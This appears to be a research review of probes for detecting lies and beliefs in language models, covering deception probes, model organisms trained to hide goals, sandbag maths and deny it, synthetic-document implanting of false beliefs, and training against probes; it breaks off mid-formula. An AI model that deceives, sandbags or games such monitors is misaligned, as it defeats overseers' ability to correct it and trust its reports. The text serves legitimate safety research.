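Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, instructed a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the training data leave out the last five tokens of each reply. The probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" without the word "largest", so it can learn how the model represents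 an intention to deceive, but not whether the statement is true.

The method scores a new reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens. The threshold for calling a reply deceptive is set with the aim of flagging only 1% of replies to ordinary requests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on scenarios such as concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, and role-playing. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the model deceived spontaneously in such scenarios, whereas the probe was trained on instructed deception. The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%.

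*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The described method sets the threshold using each reply's average score, but the code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies and took their 99th percentile. With the corrected threshold, the share of deceptive replies caught in the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

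The two thresholds can differ a lot when replies vary in length. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score above 0, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0. With that threshold, the probe flags both short replies, twice the intended rate of 1%, and also catches a lie that averages 2. Averaging within each reply first puts the threshold at 3, so the probe misses that lie. Whatever caused the difference in the real data, the drop to 73.2% implies that the original threshold flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

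The correction doesn't affect how well the probe ranks replies. Natarajan and colleagues describe the original result as AUROCs above 0.96, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

Even the ranking was much worse on other material. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets, it averaged 0.689. On questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressure a model to contradict a fact it has learned, the probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

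Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for 2.7%. So they wrote pairs of instructions aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. A single probe chosen on separate validation data averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets, while picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On the MASK questions, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. They conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and use a probe for each.

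The 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its score on the test data, and the best of many probes looks good partly by luck. They report that on synthetic data, probes matched in advance to a known kind of deception often beat the original one, but this helps only if an auditor knows what kind of lie to expect.

A probe can also score high without detecting lying. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies, yet probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly found that many existing probes track whether a model is complying with an instruction, or how probable its reply is. Such a probe could easily fail on a lie that nobody asked for, and truth probes had already failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

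### When a lie and an honest answer have the same words

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies, written by four open models, across seven datasets. Probes trained on pairs of instructions performed near chance on most of the datasets at the usual threshold. A language model that read the transcripts did best overall, but it failed on lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone.

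In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they answer correctly elsewhere. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.936 for a similar probe trained at the model's middle layer, but at the usual threshold that probe caught none of the 139 lies. Its ranking may not reflect what the model knows, since 125 of the lies were denials of knowledge and most of the honest replies weren't. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

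Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with identical or near-identical wording. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were exactly "I do not know the answer." To tell the lies from the honest replies, they built a knowledge direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. They compared this direction with 1,000 random directions and with persona directions, which run from the model's average activation in honest roles to its average in deceptive ones.

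| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Level that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

Some random directions did surprisingly well, so an AUROC of 0.72 isn't evidence of a signal here. The knowledge direction clearly beat them on Llama and Mistral and barely beat them on Qwen. It didn't beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. This is some evidence that activations on a denial reflect whether the model knows the answer, but it isn't conclusive. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so a direction could separate them by responding to differences between the questions.

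In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used the same benchmark to test how well detectors work on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. They trained small neural networks on replies to true-or-false questions, which the model had been instructed to answer either truthfully or deceptively. With the most training data and full access to activations, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on lies of this kind and 0.67 on three other kinds. In most cases, more training data made the detectors slightly worse on the other kinds, probably because they learned more about the instruction.

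The worst results, 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, came from a dataset in which models under pressure give a different answer to a hazardous question than they usually do. Faulty labels may partly explain these results, since a model that contradicts a wrong official answer may be telling the truth. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama part of this dataset, it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies.

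### Prompted lies and trained secrets

Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether lie detection gets harder as models become more capable, and whether it works on lies that come from training. They compared four detectors:

- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and the model's written reasoning but not the instructions it had received
- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe
- a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?"
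- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a reply and uses the probabilities of the answers, without looking at activations

For the first question, they tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on trivia that each model answered correctly when nothing encouraged it to lie. They then asked the same questions again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

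The judge improved partly because two of the less capable models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, don't write out their reasoning before they answer. Its accuracy was only 0.53 on Llama and 0.60 on Gemma. Cooney and colleagues caution that a prompt to play a role may lead a model to adopt the false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie.

For the second question, they trained model organisms (models with a known hidden behaviour), applying seven designs to each of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Of the 14 resulting models, 13 lied consistently enough to use. One design treats every user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English and denies doing so. Others invent citations, promote themselves, steer users away from harming animals, or flatter people who seem to work at a particular company.

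To make each organism, Cooney and colleagues described the behaviour in a prompt, collected about 2,000 replies that included the model's reasoning, had another model tidy them up, and trained on the tidied replies without the prompt. The organism states its secret in its reasoning but denies it in its answer. They kept only the lies where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

The organisms could simply be reciting reasoning learned this way, so the researchers also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, the organism that believes its user is female translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". The gender organisms assumed the trained gender in 60% of such tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some that were disguised.

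The table shows the median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies labelled honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
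| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached 0.82 on trained lies. The two probes' performance fell less than their balanced accuracy suggests. With an AUROC of 0.75, they still tended to score lies above honest replies, but the threshold taken from ordinary requests was in the wrong place.

To test whether the training or the kind of lie caused the poor results, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe and the unrelated questions again scored at or near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its earlier problem probably came from the training.

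### Larger probes on the same secrets

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results on the same seven designs in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half contain a falsehood, usually one evident from the transcript itself, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's output. Their probes read six layers and many tokens at once, and the largest probe is a small transformer.

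They asked each organism about a hidden goal it had and others it didn't, removed the reasoning, and had the probe compare a "Yes" with a "No" after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, including one new one, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism. In one comparison, two organisms gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which the text can't explain because both denials were the same.

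These scores aren't comparable with Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracy, but they are well above the earlier AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75. However, the probabilities the organisms gave to "Yes" and "No" did as well as the largest probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The probes may therefore be reading something that the models' output probabilities already showed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the new organism to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the same model is lying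 when it denies the goal to enterprise customers but sincere when it denies it to free users. It may then have no belief about the goal that it relies on across contexts.

### The circularity of ground truth

To count a reply as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, and showing this is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that a test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect in some setting.

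Their own study used a judge that reads the model's reasoning. They had discarded lies whose reasoning didn't clearly show what the model believed, so the judge was bound to do well, and its score of 0.82 is partly a result of that choice. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning before running their probes, but they too had kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the reasoning. Neither study can show how a detector performs on lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, where a probe would be most useful.

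Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might believe it, or might have learned to produce the sentence without recognising that it is false. In either case, a probe that finds no lie could be right. Llama-3.3-70B, the basis of many earlier organisms, also gives unreliable reports of its own behaviour. Before any such training, it falsely reported four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

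Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss the harder problem of labelling strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. The label depends on the system's goals as well as its beliefs. Their analogy is a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting to the name. Researchers can vary the situation and see whether the behaviour follows what the other party believes, but Smith and colleagues argue that whether a current model is being strategically deceptive may not always have an answer.

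### Which answer does the model recognise?

Another approach is to look directly for what the model knows, rather than for a sign that it is lying. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

The method gives a model a multiple-choice question and takes the activation x at the last token of each option. From questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto calculates a direction:

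w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

For a new question, each option gets the score x · w, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognises. If the options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3, that is the second. If the model answers with the third instead, the gap of 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 suggests that it is hiding the answer it recognises. The gap should be small when the model doesn't know the answer.

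Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models didn't know the answer to and 25% for guessing. It succeeded 85% of the time on a model trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger, and 63% on a model trained to imitate a weaker one, which is a more natural way to underperform. Adding the direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

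This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's knowledge stays readable while it gives a different answer. The method reads the options in the question before the model has written anything, which may be why it works more consistently than probes on the lie itself. But finding w normally requires an answer key, and the tests cover questions where the model's belief is true. Questions that a model sincerely gets wrong would test belief better, because the recognised option should then be the model's own wrong answer. Detecting that a model was hiding an answer was also harder than reading the answer. On three altered models, the AUROC for telling hidden answers from unknown ones ranged from 0.718 to 0.892, and on one of them a detector that used only the model's behaviour did slightly better.

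Dingeto ran the same test on models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Recognition dropped to about the level seen on questions whose answers the model had never known. But other researchers have recovered much of this kind of knowledge from unlearned models with a little further training, so low recognition doesn't prove that the information is gone from the weights.

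### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for finding out what a model is doing. It needs only a moderate signal and can be useful even if it responds to something that accompanies lying rather than to lying itself. Under the strong hope, a detector can support a claim such as "we are at least 95% sure that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal", regardless of what the model says.

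The evidence supports the weak hope. The Did-You-Lie probe kept some of its signal on trained lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes ranked most of them correctly, and Dingeto's method recovered many hidden answers.

The strong hope is still far off. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in Cooney and colleagues' study, the best detector that didn't read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. Suppose it correctly labels 91% of lies and 91% of honest replies, and an auditor starts with even odds that a denial is a lie. If the detector labels the denial honest, the chance that it is a lie is still 0.09/(0.09 + 0.91), or 9%. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies, which would raise that chance to 35%. Asking again would help only if the detector's errors were independent, and a detector that misclassifies one kind of lie will tend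 to do so again. The tests also didn't include models trained to evade the detectors, and the detectors would presumably do worse on those.

Cooney and colleagues give a reason to pursue the strong hope anyway. A model that carries out a sophisticated plan over many conversations without being caught may have to be aware of its goal in all of them, so evidence about its beliefs could reveal more than a few samples of its behaviour would. But they also think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal and isn't aware enough of it to report it. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag that model, because it would sincerely deny having the goal.

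## Do edited and implanted facts come to be represented as true?

A probe that tracks a model's beliefs should also track false beliefs that researchers implant. If a model has come to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, the probe should score that claim as true, even though the usual temperature is 350°F.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of giving a model false facts: stating them in the prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, and training on synthetic documents. Only training on the documents regularly led the model to maintain the false claims under pressure.

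### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of generated documents that take a false claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues adapted it from earlier work at Anthropic, and their version has four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, propose specific documents of each type, write them, and revise them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of about $80 per claim.
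3. Put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train a finished chat model to predict the text of all these documents, but not the marker itself.

One objection to factual editing is that nobody knows what else should change if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The first step partly answers this, because the description can specify what else changes. For example, a description of a world in which gravity follows an inverse cube law can specify whether a year is still the same length.

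To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that contradicted the description, supported the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders. They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and having them state the claim directly helped a lot, while making them realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. Replacing technical language with plain language lowered some scores.

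Models trained on 40,000 documents written from many different prompts gave about the same answers to direct questions as models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, but they were much more likely to use the claim when reasoning about related subjects. Models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most.

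Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the most implausible claims, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. When they instead trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true, the model no longer held the claim once they removed the instruction. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

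### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They measure whether the model uses the claim in distant inferences, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles that of genuine knowledge.

They tested 24 false claims, mostly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and sorted them by plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as the inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five concerned events before the model's training data ended, and five were about later events.

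For the first measure, they gave the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the scores leave out ambiguous responses. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, though less so on egregious claims, while weight editing mostly failed.

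AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because it links one subject to one object, while these claims are whole stories. Slocum and colleagues broke each story into single-sentence edits, but short sentences lost the connections between facts, and long ones gave AlphaEdit noisy representations to edit. Adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help. The result shows that AlphaEdit can't implant a complicated story, which is harder than changing a single fact, such as a tower's location.

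For the second measure, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was egregious. The model given the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

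In Qwen3-32B, belief barely changed when the model wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Prior plausibility mattered more, as the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

### What truth probes read

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false answers to questions about which category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. The probe read the last token of the answer at layer 35. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims, once with the false answer and once with the true one. They counted a claim as believed only when the probe scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

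By this standard, both prompting and synthetic documents implanted most claims outside the egregious group. Slocum and colleagues report that weight editing consistently performed poorly.

The prompting result casts doubt on what the probe measures. Prompted models gave up these claims when challenged, which suggests that they didn't believe them, but the probe still scored the claims as true. The probe may have been detecting whether an answer was the one the model would give in that conversation. Consistent with this explanation, adding the instruction to answer from first principles lowered the probe's scores more for prompted models than for models trained on documents.

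Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter test called adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They then trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, using real-world truth as the label, and tested it on the remaining one. If the probe classifies a held-out implanted falsehood as false, something in the activations still distinguishes it from genuine knowledge.

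That something is not necessarily disbelief. Suppose the first component of an activation encodes whether the model treats a statement as true, and the second encodes how surprising the training documents made the statement sound.

| Statement | Activation | Ordinary probe, weights (1, 0) | Adversarial probe, weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
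| Cakes bake at 450°F (implanted) | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Cakes bake at 350°F (replaced) | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

The adversarial probe classifies all four statements correctly, even though the model in this example fully believes the implanted false claim. The implanted true claims help test whether the probe merely recognises synthetic training data, because such a probe would misclassify them. But the probe could still be responding to how surprising a claim seems, since the training documents probably describe false claims as surprising more often than true ones.

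Slocum and colleagues broke an adversarial probe down into more interpretable features and found signs of both surprise and disbelief. Some features responded to how normal or conventional something was, and the synthetic documents did contain many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Other features responded to conspiracy theories, false claims about geography and history, and hypothetical scenarios.

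The adversarial probe detected most implanted falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

| Implanted claims | Behaviour under challenge | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Often abandoned | Mixed | Detected as false |
| Subtle | Mostly kept | Mostly scored as true | Detected as false |
| Events before the cutoff | Mostly kept | Mostly scored as true | Three of five escaped |
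| Events after the cutoff | Mostly kept | Mostly scored as true | All escaped |

Slocum and colleagues conclude that no direction reliably separates the implanted claims that escaped detection from genuine knowledge. Their test supports only the weaker conclusion that no direction found on the other 59 topics works on the remaining one, so a direction specific to that topic could still exist. For events after its training cutoff, the model had never learned the truth, and it often treated the false version as plausible before being trained on it. These cases therefore don't show that training can erase a contrary belief.

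### Readings before and after training

The LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares probe readings before and after synthetic document training on two smaller Llama-3 models. Its probe is a difference of averages computed on Marks and Tegmark's Spanish vocabulary sentences and their negations, which are plain statements, unlike the data behind Slocum and colleagues' probe. The table shows, for each claim, the average probability the probe gave that statements of the claim are true.

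| Implanted claim | 3B model, before and after | 8B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.27, 0.80 | 0.09, 0.47 |
| A new dwarf planet found in 2024 | 0.94, 0.99 | 0.85, 0.94 |
| Mathematics varies by location | 0.68, 0.89 | 0.40, 0.94 |

Every reading rose, which suggests the effect doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format. But the cake claim still scored slightly below 0.5 in the 8B model, and the invented planet already scored high before training, perhaps because the discovery of a dwarf planet is quite plausible.

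Readings for related statements often did not rise with those for the implanted claims. In the 8B model, readings for statements that would be more likely if mathematics varied by location rose by 0.16 on average, but readings for statements related to the cake and planet claims fell by 0.02 and 0.06. In the 3B model, readings for related statements rose in all three cases, but readings for unrelated statements changed too.

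Training on false claims also brought the probe's readings for ordinary true and false statements closer together. In the 8B model, the gap between their averages fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe didn't remove the effect. The post attributes the smaller gap to the falsehoods, because training on two sets of ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged. But training on a set of mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to shrink the gap.

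A more direct source of confusion is that training on a single subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that synthetic document training biases activations towards the implanted subject. Using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduces the bias. Slocum and colleagues could identify the subject by comparing the original and trained models' activations on unrelated web pages. A change in a probe's score could therefore partly reflect this general bias towards the subject.

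### Making a model believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. Their experiment revisits the case that Slocum and colleagues' probe got wrong, in which a model goes along with a prompted claim without believing it.

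Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts, putting the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They trained the model to predict only the document, not the tag. They added documents about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. Then they put new false claims in the tag and asked the model questions about them.

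The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without attributing it to the prompt, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, the main model came close to models trained separately on each claim, except for events after the cutoff. On practical tasks such as debugging code, the main model mentioned the prompt much more often.

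A second stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning its source. They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the activations, using a tool called the Jacobian lens:

token scores = U × norm(Jh)

Here h is an activation from a middle layer, and J is a matrix that approximates how changes in h affect the final activation. The model's final steps, normalisation and multiplication by U, then convert Jh into a score for every token. The scores indicate which words the activation makes more likely, including words the model never writes. At each position, Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

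The table gives the average count just after the model has read the claim in the tag.

| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about this claim | 0.006 | – |
| Trained on documents about a different claim | 0.324 | – |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

So the signs of disbelief almost disappeared after a model was trained on the claim or trained to trust the tag. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result, so training probably hadn't just moved the signal where the original lens couldn't detect it.

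But a low count doesn't show that the model represents the claim as true, because the model may have stopped checking it. Sutradhar and Roger put false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets in the prompt without the tag. The count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones, so training had weakened the response to false statements even when the prompt didn't mark them as trustworthy. Inside the tag, the count fell from 1.46 to almost zero. Applying a truth probe to the same activations would help distinguish belief from a lack of checking.

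Results under challenge were also mixed. After two rebuttals, the original model still asserted the claim in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained on documents and 55% after the second stage. Models trained separately on each claim continued to assert it more often. If the count measured belief, rebuttals should have worked better on claims with higher counts. They did after the second stage (rank correlation −0.37), but there was no relationship before it (0.03). In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of responses to simple questions followed the claim, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt.

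Training models on separate false claims also made them more likely to call invented things real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.343 for models trained on a single false claim and 0.116 for the model trained to believe the tag. If training makes a model more likely to accept invented things in general, a higher probe score for one implanted claim may not show a specific belief in it. Researchers need to compare that score with the scores of similar falsehoods that they didn't implant.

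### What implanted falsehoods reveal about probes

Slocum and colleagues conclude that a model believes an implanted falsehood if a probe classifies it as true, and that the model still "knows" it is false if the probe classifies it as false. This rule assumes that the probe measures belief, so researchers can't also use it to show that the probe does. That requires separate evidence of belief from the model's behaviour.

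When plausible claims were implanted with documents, the models used them widely and defended them, and ordinary probes scored them as true. The probes therefore tracked what the models had learned, even when it was false. The results for egregious claims are also consistent with a probe that measures belief, since models gave up many of these claims and the probe often scored them as false. The results for prompted claims are not consistent with this, because the ordinary probe scored the claims as true but the models then abandoned them.

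The results for subtle claims are the hardest to interpret. Models mostly defended these claims and ordinary probes scored them as true, but the adversarial probe classified them as false. Either the models retained some disbelief that the behavioural tests missed, or the probe detected a trace of the training. Slocum and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even where behaviour and probes agree, the results don't show that the probe detects belief. Training on 40,000 documents makes a claim more probable as text, makes it look like common opinion, and makes it the answer the model will give. A probe that detected any of these rather than belief would also change its reading.

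A model might also only be playing the part of a believer, and the post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish this from belief. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this argument. When they instructed a model to pretend a claim was true, it did well on simple questions but, unlike models trained on documents, did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. But training could still produce a role that persists under scrutiny. The post considers testing with harmful claims, which a model might refuse to play along with, but finds that this isn't reliable either. Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether a model believes an implanted claim is basically the same problem as checking any other belief.

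Training on better-matched documents could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could train one model on documents that assert the cake claim, and another on documents that repeat it just as often but reject it as a mistake most bakers make. Both sets should use the same vocabulary and express the same amount of surprise. A probe that detects belief should score the claim as true only in the first model, while one that detects familiar wording or common opinion should score it as true in both. Researchers should train the probe on unrelated plain statements and apply it before the model is given a question.

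They could then push the claim's activation towards "false" in the first model and ask it to estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. If the estimate returned to the original model's, and pushing in random directions didn't have the same effect, the model was probably using that representation as a belief.

To tell a shallow belief from a faulty probe, researchers would need a model that never learned the truth. They could train two small models from scratch on the same text, except that the false claim would replace the true one throughout the first model's copy. If that model used the false claim as readily as its other facts but the probe still scored the claim as false, the probe would almost certainly be at fault.

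## Ways to build a truth signal into training

Most methods for training a chat assistant reward answers that a person or another model prefers, so they can also reward falsehoods that the rater misses. A signal from the model's activations could help, because the correct answer can often be read from them even when the model outputs a different one. A probe also needs only a small calculation, while checking a factual claim by other means may take a large model and several web searches.

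The main risk is that the model learns to satisfy the probe while still writing falsehoods. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) mentions that Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". How easily a model can satisfy the probe without being truthful depends partly on where the signal enters training.

### Labels, rewards, loss terms and restrictions

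The least direct design uses a probe to label preference data. Wehner and Fritz, whose target was toxic language, had a model write five answers to each prompt. The answer their probe rated least toxic became the preferred one, y⁺, and the answer it rated most toxic became the rejected one, y⁻. For truthfulness, a truth probe would do the ranking. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

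loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from the original model, and β is a constant (0.1 in their experiment). Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, receives only two texts and a label for which is preferred. The labels come from the original model's activations, so later changes to the activations can't affect them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) also uses its lie detector only for labelling.

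A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new answers and training raises

reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the original model's probabilities. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If three answers earn 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so training makes the third more probable and the other two less so. The optimiser receives only one number per answer, with no information about how the probe computed it. The probe can compute that number from the model in training or from a fixed copy of the original. Because the model explores as it trains, it may find answers that score well for bad reasons.

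With a term in the loss, the optimiser sees much more. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's output to the ordinary loss for predicting text:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the activation h, and λ sets its weight. The optimiser calculates how p(h) changes with each component of h, then traces this back to the model's weights. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which applies the idea to honesty, uses a probe score z that is positive for dishonesty and averages the following over the tokens of a reply:

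probe loss = max(0, 1 + z)

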